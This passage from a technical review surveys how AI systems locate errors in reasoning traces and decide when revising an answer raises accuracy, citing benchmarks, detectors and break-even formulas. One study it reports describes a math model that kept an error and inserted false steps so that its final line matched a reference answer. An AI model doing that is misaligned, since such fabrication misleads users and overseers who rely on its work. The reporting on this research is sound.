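| **GPT-5.5** | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model)** | 78.3 | – | 37.4 | – |

With thinking off, the language models lost 20 to 29 points outside mathematics, and the reward model lost 41. A developer who picks a detector by its ProcessBench score could therefore find that it does much worse on chemistry or legal-style deduction. Thinking usually helped, but not always. For example, on abductive problems, which ask for the most likely cause, Qwen3-4B's score dropped from 19.0 to 5.8 when it thought first.

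The two kinds of model also erred in different directions. On faulty solutions, GPT-5.5 without thinking flagged the right step 40% of the time, an earlier step 42% of the time, and a later step or none 18% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter reward model flagged the right step 27% of the time, an earlier one 17%, and a later one or none 57%. If a rewriter restarts from the flagged step, the steps it keeps are still correct when the flag is too early, so GPT-5.5 is more useful for that purpose than its score suggests. Its tendency to flag early is also likely to produce false alarms on correct solutions.

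Detectors also miss some types of error more often than others. The four best reward models missed 67% of errors in background knowledge on average, compared with 29% for the four best language models. The language models missed computational errors most often, at 36%. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 missed 43% of computational errors, many of which a calculator could have checked.

Proofs are harder still to check, because a true statement without enough support counts as a mistake. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. The results suggest that detecting a mistake in a proof is much easier than locating it. GPT-5, the best detector, scored 89.5 for deciding whether a whole solution was sound but only 69.7 for identifying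 the first wrong step, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5.

Weak detectors on this benchmark passed almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracies on sound and faulty solutions had an average of 49% and a harmonic mean of 2.5%, which implies that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and located about 1% of the errors.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to mark 3,197 errors in traces by two other models on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a sample of 48 marked errors and confirmed 87.5%. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that the true rate could easily be 75% or 94%, and two models from one company may overlook the same things. All the traces had already failed, so the experiment did not measure false alarms on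 correct work.

Li and colleagues then turned each error into a short question about that one operation and gave the question four times to the model that had made the error. For 84% of the errors, the model answered correctly at least three times. So most of these errors were slips rather than gaps in ability. A detector that isolates a single operation and has the model redo it might catch many of them, although in this study GPT-6 Astra had already picked out the operation to test.

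### Where an error starts and where it shows

Checking a trace from the beginning and stopping at the first bad step can give the wrong location, because an early step may look fine until a later step depends on it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this with PRO, a procedure that checks each step in two directions. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the earlier steps support the step, and the outgoing check tests whether the step gives a valid basis for the next one.

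Suppose a model solving the bakery problem writes "¾ × 168 = 126 rolls" as step 2, without saying whether these are the rolls sold or the rolls left, and then "126 ÷ 6 = 21 bags" as step 3. Step 2 passes the incoming check because the arithmetic is right. It fails the outgoing check because the rolls sold in the morning don't go into bags. This disagreement shows that there is an error around steps 2 and 3, but not which step contains it.

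PRO then breaks those two steps into smaller ones and checks again, which in this example would expose the missing subtraction. If the problem disappears in the smaller steps, PRO no longer flags the pair. If it persists, a language model proposes a shortlist of steps where the error might have started, and PRO compares them using trial rewrites. The candidates can come from anywhere in the trace, since the error may not have started at the step that first looked suspicious.

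Wang and colleagues prove that incoming checks alone cannot always find the earliest visible problem, because two traces can receive the same incoming verdicts at every step and still differ in whether one step supports the next. The proof applies directly to the step-by-step prompts of Tyen and colleagues, which hide everything after the step under review. Yet GPT-4 did better with those prompts than with the whole trace, so later steps help only a model that can use them. Wang and colleagues report that their method locates errors better than their baselines on open-form, medical and structured reasoning tasks, but it requires a second check on most steps and further calls wherever the checks disagree.

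### Correcting first and comparing

A system can also find an error by writing a correction first and comparing it with the original, much as ERRANT extracts edits from a corrected sentence. If a model corrects the original bakery solution with as few changes as possible, steps 1 and 2 stay the same and step 3 becomes 168 − 126 = 42, so the error is located at step 3, the first step that differs.

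*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested a version of this idea on 1,002 wrong solutions to school problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder ones. In the first condition, the model saw only the problem and the wrong solution. In the second, it also saw a reference solution. In the third, it used the reference to correct the wrong solution while keeping the original method, and then identified the first error with the corrected version available to it.

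Most models located errors more accurately when they saw the reference, and correcting the solution first usually helped more. On the school problems, Llama 3 70B located the error 43% of the time with neither aid, 50% with the reference, and 61% with its own corrected version. On the harder set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 39% to 44% with the reference and to 49% with its own corrected version. Picking a step at random would have been right 18% of the time on the school problems and 10% on the harder set.

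One of their examples shows why a reference solution may not be enough. A space station has three identical cylinders and 72 rooms, and the question asks how many kitchens the whole station has. The reference takes three steps, starting with dividing 72 by 3. The student sets up an equation, correctly finds 5 kitchens per cylinder in step 5, and then gives 5 as the total. Few of the student's steps match steps in the reference. The corrected version of the student's solution uses the same equation through step 5 and then multiplies by 3, so the mistake at step 6 is easy to see.

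The method fails when the correction is bad. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned to solve mathematics problems, fell from 45% to 19% on the school set when it corrected first. It often left the original error in place and added false steps later to make the last line match the reference answer, even though it could solve the same problems from scratch. Across all the models, being able to solve a problem was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution.

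A larger obstacle for self-correction is the need for a reference, since a system that had one would not need to find the error. Srivatsa and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one in which the model writes the corrected version unaided, so that success depends on its own problem-solving ability. Comparison also wrongly flags every unnecessary change as an error, such as when a model rewords step 1 only for style.

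Even with help, models struggled to locate errors that came from misreading the question. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models placed these errors much later than they occurred, but placed calculation errors too early about as often as too late. This fits the pattern that PRO targets, because a solution to the wrong question can look consistent for several steps.

### Writing one thought at a time

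Unlike the detectors described so far, the method in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* changes how the model writes its trace. The prompt asks for a single thought, which can be an observation, calculation or deduction. The model ends each thought with a marker, and a program adds the thought to the prompt and asks for the next one, until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit. The same model then reads its numbered thoughts and identifies the first wrong one.

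For comparison, the models also wrote ordinary traces in one go and located errors by quoting the faulty passage. The experiment covered eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of problems in mathematics, science and common sense. An oracle first picked out the solutions with wrong answers, so the models only had to find where the errors were.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, rather than human annotators, each marked the first wrong thought, and the experimenters used the earliest choice as the reference when the models disagreed. All three chose the same thought in 51% of cases, and their choices were within one step of each other in 74%. A model's own choice left a clean prefix if it fell on or before this reference, which happened in 60 to 80% of cases for traces written thought by thought and in 30 to 45% for ordinary traces.

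A model could always leave an error-free prefix by marking the first thought as the mistake, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference location, so this strategy does not explain their results. Smaller models more often chose a thought after that location.

The gap between the two kinds of trace is large, but its cause is less certain. The model wrote the two kinds differently and also reported errors differently, by number in one and by quotation in the other. Numbering the steps of an ordinary trace afterwards might give part of the benefit, but the experimenters avoided this because small models were unreliable at marking their own steps. The reference locations were also less reliable for ordinary traces, where the three judges agreed on the error's location in only 58% of cases, even with a tolerance of a tenth of the solution's length. The percentages are better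 evidence that the structure helps than of how often a model finds the true error.

Without the oracle, poor error detection held the models back. A single self-check flagged 68% of wrong answers, but it also flagged 33% of right ones.

### Training a detector

In a few settings, a program can find every error. Li and colleagues also trained models to search for solutions in a formal language, where each line records one move, and a program replayed 24,000 of these searches to find the first illegal line in each. Of the 5,318 first errors, 92% were on lines where the model had to register a new position or recognize one it had already visited, though such lines made up 57% of the total. A developer who knows where errors cluster can concentrate the checks there. A program cannot replay ordinary prose this way, so the alternative is to train a model on examples of errors.

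Tyen and colleagues tested whether error finding carries over to unfamiliar problems by training a small version of PaLM 2 on four of their five tasks and testing it on the fifth. The small model beat the much larger PaLM 2 with a whole-trace prompt on four of the five tasks. On brackets, it scored 34%, compared with 11% for the larger model.

However, that prompt was a weak baseline. With the better of the two step-by-step prompts, the large model scored 56% on tracking objects, compared with the trained classifier's 38%, and 38% on logical deduction, compared with 6%. The classifier still scored higher on the other three tasks. All its scores were well below 60 to 70%, the accuracy at which restarting from the flagged step began to gain more than it lost on most tasks in a simulation by Tyen and colleagues.

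*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a detector trained on far more data that also works on a finer scale. It gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be part of an error. It doesn't write an explanation, so it takes much less compute to run than a reasoning model.

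To make the training data, Min and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of many mathematics problems. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, acted as critics, repeatedly reading the answers and quoting the passages they judged faulty. Because the critics often paraphrased, another model matched their quotations to the exact words of the answer. Each token's label was a weighted average of the critics' verdicts, with weights derived from a small set of answers that stronger models had labelled. With all four critics, the weighted labels scored 78 against the stronger models' labels, compared with 60 for a simple average.

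Because faulty tokens are rare, Min and colleagues gave them more weight in training. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and tested them against labels from GPT-5 and o3. On answers with errors they computed F1 over tokens, this time from ordinary precision and recall. On answers without errors they computed the share of tokens that the detector left alone. The results on the MATH-500 problems were:

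| Detector | F1 on faulty answers | Tokens left alone in sound answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-0.6B before training** | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| **TokenHD-0.6B** | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| **TokenHD-8B** | 64.6 | 98.7 |
| **QwQ-32B** | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| **o4-mini** | 71.4 | 99.9 |

A detector with 0.6 billion parameters beat QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times its size. On these problems, a larger TokenHD mainly reduced false flags. The last column gives the share of tokens wrongly flagged in sound answers, not the share of sound answers that contain a false flag. If TokenHD-0.6B wrongly flags 5% of these tokens, that is 20 tokens on average in a 400-token answer. The false flags may be concentrated in a few answers or spread over nearly all of them, so a system that revises every flagged answer might revise only a few sound answers or nearly all of them.

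The detector generalized only partly to new material. The 8-billion-parameter version, trained only on mathematics, scored 49 and 41 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code to the training data raised those scores to 74 and 70 without hurting performance on mathematics. Additional training helped much less when a different model wrote the answers. The score on mathematics fell from 65 to 41 when the answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and training on some of that model's answers, along with the code, raised it only to 42. A developer who replaces the model that writes the answers may therefore need to test the detector again, even if the task stays the same.

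### Reading the model's confidence

The model that wrote an answer may also hold information about the answer's quality that does not appear in the text. An obvious signal is the probability the model gave to the answer's tokens. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that if a model always picks the most probable token, the probabilities that determined its answer will also favor that answer afterwards. Detecting an error therefore requires a second, partly independent evaluation. They compare this to a person who fails to recall a name but recognizes that a suggested one is wrong.

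In a test of this idea, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. The model stated its confidence in each answer and later judged whether the answer was right. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught only 32% of its errors, with a false alarm rate of 2%. More than four in five of the answers it flagged were wrong.

The stated confidence predicted these verdicts much better than token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Stated confidence scored 0.74 at predicting which wrong answers the model would reject, and token probabilities scored 0.48.

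Signals inside the network did even better. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, at the line break right after the answer, and trained a simple classifier on them. Among wrong answers, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward signals. The model computes these activations before it reads the instruction to check the answer, so it seems to evaluate the answer without being asked.

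A causal experiment by Kumaran and colleagues supports this. When they scrambled the answer's representation, the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the activations at that one line break recovered about 74% of this ability. Removing only those activations did no damage, apparently because the answer's last token carries the same information.

The classifier predicts the model's judgment of its answer, not whether the answer is true, so these figures are easy to overrate. It could provide that judgment early, but a copy of the judgment would still miss the 68% of errors that the model misses. Stated confidence predicted whether an answer was true with an AUROC of 0.74, and token probabilities did so with 0.76. Both are useful but far from decisive. A classifier trained on true labels might find errors that the model approves, but testing this would take a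 different experiment.

The activations also weakly predicted which errors the model could fix. Among wrong answers that the model later changed, they predicted a successful change with an AUROC of 0.61, while the outward signals did no better than chance. The pattern was clearer in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the AUROC was 0.77. Using activations requires access to a model's internals, which companies seldom give to users of their commercial models. The answers were also short facts or labels, so the signal applies to a whole answer and doesn't locate an error within a long trace.

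### Steps, spans and tokens

A detector that does give a location can point to a step, to a span of words or to individual tokens. For the slip in the bakery solution, the options look like this:

| Unit | Possible flag | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Step** | Step 3 | Clear boundaries between steps |
| **Span** | "168 − 126 = 48" | An exact quotation from the text |
| **Token** | "48" | A trained model and a threshold for its scores |

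Steps are a useful unit for locating errors in reasoning because a reader can judge the claim in each one and a rewriter can restart from a step boundary. Min and colleagues object that free-form text often has no clear boundaries. Sun and colleagues had this problem when they built LSR-Ben. Some models wrote fragments and others packed several deductions into a paragraph, so the team had Qwen3-32B insert new breaks to even out the steps. Long steps also make a detector look more precise than it is, because placing an error in step 3 doesn't narrow the search much if step 3 fills half a page.

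Flagging spans or tokens suits prose better, where a narrow flag helps keep the edit small. In a calculation, a flag this narrow can be misleading because the rewriter also has to redo the later steps that use the flagged number.

Omissions are hard to locate at any scale because the missing words have no position. The student in the space station problem never multiplied by 3, and the error shows only in the next statement, which gives 5 kitchens as the total. A step detector can flag that statement and a token detector can flag the 5, but 5 is the correct number of kitchens in each cylinder, and the answer needs another step more than a different digit.

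## Deciding when a flag should trigger a revision

A system need not revise every answer its detector flags, since the flag may be wrong or the rewriter may fail to fix a real error. A gate is a rule for deciding whether to generate a revision. The simplest gate sends every flagged answer to the rewriter. Whether this helps depends on how often the flags are right, how often the rewriter fixes wrong answers, and how often it spoils correct ones.

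### The break-even point

With p for the share of answers that are right before revision, the formula from the first section reads:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate

Accuracy rises only if the recovery rate is more than p/(1 − p) times the harm rate. This ratio climbs steeply as the first answers get better:

| Initial accuracy (p) | Break-even ratio of recovery to harm | Highest harm rate that perfect recovery could offset |
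|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 3 | 33% |
| **90%** | 9 | 11% |
| **95%** | 19 | 5.3% |
| **99%** | 99 | 1.0% |

As Fernando Reitich points out in *Correction and Corruption*, a model that starts at 95% accuracy and breaks more than 1 in 19 of its right answers will become less accurate even if it fixes every wrong one.

Equivalently, revision helps if initial accuracy is below recovery/(recovery + harm). *AMTFV* (2026) describes a system that uses tools to verify mathematical answers. Across 1,190 answers from seven models, it fixed 18.4% of the wrong ones and broke 2.8% of the right ones. If those rates held for every model, the system would raise the accuracy of any model that starts below 87%. A competing system, ProgCo, fixed 9.4% and broke 3.7%, so its threshold would be 72%.

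A high harm rate matters much less when few of the initial answers are right. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models critique and revise their own answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Their counts imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong answers. Its accuracy still rose from 11% to 13.5%. That gain was not statistically significant, and with so few right answers, the second pass may have mostly replaced one set of guesses with another.

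### What paired counts reveal

Reitich measured both rates in several experiments with small open models. In one, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after reading another model's worked solutions.

| Model and the solutions it read | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after reading | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2, reading Mistral's** | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |
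| **Mistral, reading Llama 3.2's** | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |

Llama 3.2 would have lost accuracy even if it had fixed all 81 of its wrong answers. It turned 27% of its right answers into wrong ones, compared with 6% for Mistral, so its higher starting accuracy only partly explains its lower score. Neither model was told to criticise what it read, so the experiment measures the effect of extra information rather than of review.

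Extra information also did harm in a programming experiment. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their unit tests. Reitich then had the model revise those 357, which broke 28 of them, a harm rate of 8%. When the revision prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the same task, the number of broken programs rose to 100, or 28%. Of the programs that failed under only one of the two prompts, 83 failed with Mistral's material and 11 without it. Because every program worked at the start, the experiment cannot show whether the material would have helped repair failing ones. A developer who adds context to a rewriter's prompt should still measure the harm rate again, because here it rose even though the model and instructions stayed the same.

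The order in which answers are listed can affect which one a model chooses. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers that Llama 3.2 had given to each of 200 school mathematics problems. With the original answer listed first, Qwen kept it 79% of the time. After the answers were shuffled, Qwen kept the original only 28% of the time and still picked whichever answer came first 68% of the time. Shuffling raised the estimated harm rate from 1.7% to 8.4% and the recovery rate from 26% to 35%. The low harm rate in the original order was therefore partly due to Qwen's preference for the first option.

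The rates also depend on the mix of problems. Reitich estimated them on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, then used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, the predictions were off by less than one percentage point on average. When the new problems all came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, or 3.8 points if the rates had been estimated on that level alone. A gate tuned on easy questions may therefore work poorly on hard ones.

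When researchers publish only total accuracy, readers may be unable to tell how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks right ones. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review and revise its answers to 200 school math problems from GSM8K. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich shows that this result fits anything from no fixes and 8 broken answers to 9 fixes and 17 broken answers. In the first case, revision never helped, so a gate could at best have prevented the loss. In the second, the model fixed all 9 of its errors, and a good gate would have made revision very useful.

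The oracle version of the experiment could not change right answers to wrong ones, so its rise from 191 to 195 right answers means it fixed exactly four wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the two versions was much larger on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One round of ordinary revision cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 38%, while revision with an oracle raised it to 90%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option. They conclude that the key to self-correction is preventing changes to right answers.

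The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model improved answers on general tasks, but it found that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available. The first finding no longer holds for newer models on some tasks, but revision still improves their accuracy only when it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.

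### How precise the flags must be

Let q be the chance that the rewriter fixes a wrong answer it receives, and d the chance that it damages a right one. If unflagged answers stay unchanged, the recovery rate is recall × q and the harm rate is the false alarm rate × d, as in the first section's example. With P for the detector's precision, revising a flagged answer adds P × q right answers on average and removes (1 − P) × d of them. Revising the flagged answers therefore raises accuracy only if P × q is greater than (1 − P) × d, which is the same as:

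P > d/(q + d)

Initial accuracy does not appear in this formula because precision already reflects it. If a rewriter damages right answers as often as it fixes wrong ones, more than half the flags need to be right. If it fixes wrong answers three times as often as it damages right ones, more than a quarter of the flags need to be right.

This can be hard with real detectors. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta and colleagues had models check their own answers. One version revised an answer if a single check found it wrong. The others ran nine checks and, depending on the version, revised if any, most or all of them found the answer wrong.

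| Rule for revising | Recall | Specificity | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single check** | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| **Any of nine** | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| **Most of nine** | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| **All nine** | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Of the last two columns, one is a share of the answers that were right at first and the other is a share of those that were wrong, so subtracting one from the other does not give the change in accuracy. For the single check, subtraction gives a loss of 4.7 points, but the same rates would produce a gain of about 1 point for a model that started at 30% accuracy and a loss of about 9 points for one that started at 90%.

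The columns also average over repeated rounds of revision. With the strictest rule, the system turned 6.0% of right answers into wrong ones but wrongly flagged only 5.4%, which could not happen in a single round. So dividing one figure by the other does not give d.

As an illustration, suppose these detectors are used for a single round with p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and d = 0.1. The flags then need a precision above 25% to raise accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The single check flags about 68 of those, along with 298 of the 900 right answers. The rewriter fixes about 20 answers and breaks about 30, so accuracy falls by 0.9 points. If all nine checks must agree, only 35 wrong answers and 49 right ones are flagged. The rewriter then fixes about 10 and breaks about 5, so accuracy rises by 0.6 points.

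The table adds a weaker model that starts at 60%, with q and d unchanged.

| Rule for revising | Precision at p = 0.9 | Change at p = 0.9 (points) | Change at p = 0.6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every answer** | 10% | −6.0 | +6.0 |
| **Any of nine** | 13% | −3.4 | +7.2 |
| **Single check** | 19% | −0.9 | +6.2 |
| **Most of nine** | 21% | −0.6 | +6.6 |
| **All nine** | 42% | +0.6 | +3.8 |

Only the strictest rule helps the stronger model. The weaker model does worst with that rule and best with the one that flags answers most readily, even though that one flags 69% of correct answers. A developer who switches to a better model may therefore need a stricter rule, even if the detector and the rewriter work exactly as before.

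How the detector checks an answer can have a similar effect. In *S²R* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B caught 67% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and accepted 87% of right ones when it solved each problem again. When it tried to confirm the answer without re-solving the problem, it caught 78% of wrong answers but accepted only 77% of right ones. With the same illustrative values of q and d, re-solving would be better for a model that starts at 90% accuracy, and confirming would be better for one that starts at 60%.

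The precision formula shows whether revising a whole batch of flagged answers beats revising none, but it does not give the best cut-off. If the detector produces a reliable probability of error for each answer, the gate should revise each answer whose probability is above d/(q + d). A batch of flags with 42% precision may include some answers that are only 10% likely to be wrong, and leaving those unrevised would raise accuracy further.

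The calculation also treats q and d as fixed, but both may change with the gate. A strict detector may mostly catch obvious errors, which are easier to fix. The right answers it wrongly flags may be ones the model consistently misjudges, in which case a rewriter built on the same model would be especially likely to change them. A developer should therefore measure q and d on answers the gate flags, not on a random sample.

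The chance of a fix may also fall as models improve. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In that study, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Revision is more likely to fix a calculation than a wrong approach to the problem. If q, the chance of a fix in the example, fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the flags would need a precision above 50% instead of 25%.

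### Gates that learn when to revise

A gate can also learn from past revisions. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang tested 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations). Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer without new information.

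Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Even when accuracy rose, revision sometimes broke many right answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K by fixing 381 wrong answers, but it broke 44 of the 230 answers that were right at first, a harm rate of 19%. Llama 3.1 70B lost accuracy on BoolQ because it broke 159 right answers, but it also fixed 122 wrong ones, and a good gate could have kept those fixes.

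Tianzhu Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

The gates in this study were small classifiers that used only the first answer and information about how the model produced it, such as its confidence, its length and whether it was in the required format. After training on answers with known outcomes, the gates determined whether to request a revision. The table compares the percentage of correct answers under the gates and two simpler policies.

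| Model and benchmark | Keep every first answer | Revise every answer | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ** | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K** | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause** | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| **Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause** | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, revision lowered accuracy without the gate but raised it with the gate, which let through 276 revisions that fixed an answer and 106 that broke one. For Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself, so comparing the gated results only with the first answers would have wrongly attributed that gain to the gate. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate prevented a gain of almost 28 points. A gate is therefore worth having only if it beats both never revising and always revising.

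Tianzhu Zhang also tried choosing one of the three policies for each model and benchmark. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. It generated a median of 56.5% less text than full revision on BoolQ, but only 2% less on Corr2Cause.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the saved records do not show that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to tune it. Full paired records were available for only two of the GSM8K cases. The study also left out commercial frontier models and harder modern benchmarks.

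Some of the scores suggest problems with answer format. On GSM8K, 18 of the 28 models started below 50%, although GPT-3.5 scored 76% on the same benchmark in 2023. The scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong, so a revision could earn credit by putting a right answer in readable form. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows that format problems can change whether revision seems to help. With prompts that often cut answers short, revisions frequently ended without a readable answer, so revision seemed harmful. After the prompts were changed, most of the remaining failures were in the first answers, and revision seemed helpful for the same models and tasks.

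There is another reason to doubt the size of the gain that Qwen3-Coder's gate prevented. Three other models started at exactly 84.77% on Corr2Cause, probably because each gave the same answer to every question. If so, Qwen3-Coder's revised score of 83.7% was slightly lower than the score from always giving that answer. Revision may have moved the model towards the more common answer without improving its causal reasoning.

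*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, since replacing its gate with an oracle improved the final results only slightly. The gate uses a separate text encoder to read the question and the model's full written reasoning, so the same gate works for several models. Reading the reasoning may give it an advantage over classifiers that rely mainly on confidence and format. However, both the gate and the oracle select answers for revision based on whether they are wrong. Tianzhu Zhang notes that recognising a wrong answer is a different task from predicting a useful revision, since a wrong answer can stay wrong after another pass.

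### Newer models break fewer right answers

The newest results suggest that harm rates can fall substantially. *Rethinking Video Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) compared models that answered questions about a video after a single viewing with agents that could request closer looks. The test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions about brief actions, such as which foot a player used. Starting accuracy and the ratios in the table are calculated from the published counts and rates.

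| Model | Starting accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even ratio | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.7 Flash** | 56% | 33.4% | 20.6% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| **Qwen 3.8 Flash** | 64% | 59.5% | 14.2% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 75% | 61.0% | 5.2% | 3.0 | 11.7 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest starting accuracy of the three, so it had the most correct answers to break, but it was also the furthest above its break-even ratio. Its accuracy rose by about 11 points, compared with 3 for Qwen 3.7 Flash. On a broader set of video questions, Qwen 3.7 Flash fixed 250 answers and broke 250, leaving its accuracy unchanged, while Gemini 3.6 Flash fixed 245 and broke only 184.

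These agents could request new evidence, either clips with more frames per second or enlarged parts of the picture, so their results do not measure how well the models revise from what they already have. The single viewing and the agent's session were also separate runs with different prompts. Of the 116 right answers that Qwen 3.7 Flash appeared to break, 112 were already wrong in the agent's first round, before any new footage arrived. For that model, the harm rate mostly measures differences between two first attempts. Of the 90 answers that Qwen 3.8 Flash broke, 40 became wrong in later rounds, so new evidence did not prevent bad revisions.

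The study by Stav and colleagues is a better test of revision without new evidence. On open-ended reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro started at 81% accuracy, fixed about 9% of its wrong answers and broke only about 0.5% of its right ones. It fixed a smaller share of its wrong answers than the other four models did, as Li's proposal would predict, but it broke so few right ones that its accuracy still rose by 1.4 points. The other four broke between 7% and 25% of their right answers but still gained accuracy because they started much lower.

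A low harm rate on one task does not guarantee a low rate on another. On logic puzzles where it could check a solution against explicit conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of its right answers and fixed about 73% of its wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning problems, it broke about 38% of its right answers and fixed 20% of its wrong ones. Stav and colleagues suggest that when answers are easy to check, a model has a sound basis for leaving correct ones unchanged.

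Prompts can lower the harm rate as well. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, found that only models with a harm rate below about 0.5% avoided losing accuracy when they revised repeatedly. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 points and o3-mini gained 3.4, while GPT-5 lost accuracy. When GPT-4o mini was told to verify its answer before revising, its harm rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. The gain was small because avoiding harm does not make a model better at fixing its errors.

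### When recall matters more than precision

So far, fixing a wrong answer and breaking a right one have counted equally. If breaking a right answer is λ times as bad as leaving a wrong one unfixed, the required precision becomes λd/(q + λd). With q = 0.3 and d = 0.1, that is 25% at λ = 1, about 63% at λ = 5, and about 6% at λ = 0.2. Tianzhu Zhang's general formula includes a similar weight and a penalty for computation, but the experiments use only equal weights and no penalty.

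A high λ suits tasks where the revision goes straight to someone who cannot easily tell if it is worse than the original. Grammar correction is one example, and its F0.5 metric reflects this by favoring precision over recall. Another is automatically changing a working program, especially if its tests cover only part of what it does.

Recall should come first when a false alarm leads to a quick check instead of a rewrite. Suppose a detector looks for wrong doses in medical records and passes each flag to a pharmacist, who needs five minutes to check it. If a missed error would create ten hours of work on average, and the pharmacist recognises every real error, the checks take no more time than they save as long as at least 1 flag in 120 is right. Counting harm to patients would lower that threshold. The share of false alarms still needs a limit, because a pharmacist who sees a hundred for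 each real error may start to dismiss flags without reading them.

Automatic revision can favour recall too, if the system has a dependable way to catch bad revisions. For example, a full set of unit tests can reject most broken programs, and a system that returns to its first answer when a revision fails has a low effective d. Low initial accuracy also favours recall, as in the example of the model that starts at 60%. But if the rewriter cannot fix the errors the detector finds, so that q is near zero, each extra flag only adds a risk of damage. The system should then send its flags to a person or a more capable model, or leave the answers unchanged.

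Revising more often does not necessarily make a model more accurate. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some training methods made models correct themselves often but left them less accurate than other methods did. The paper attributes this to models also needing to learn when not to correct.

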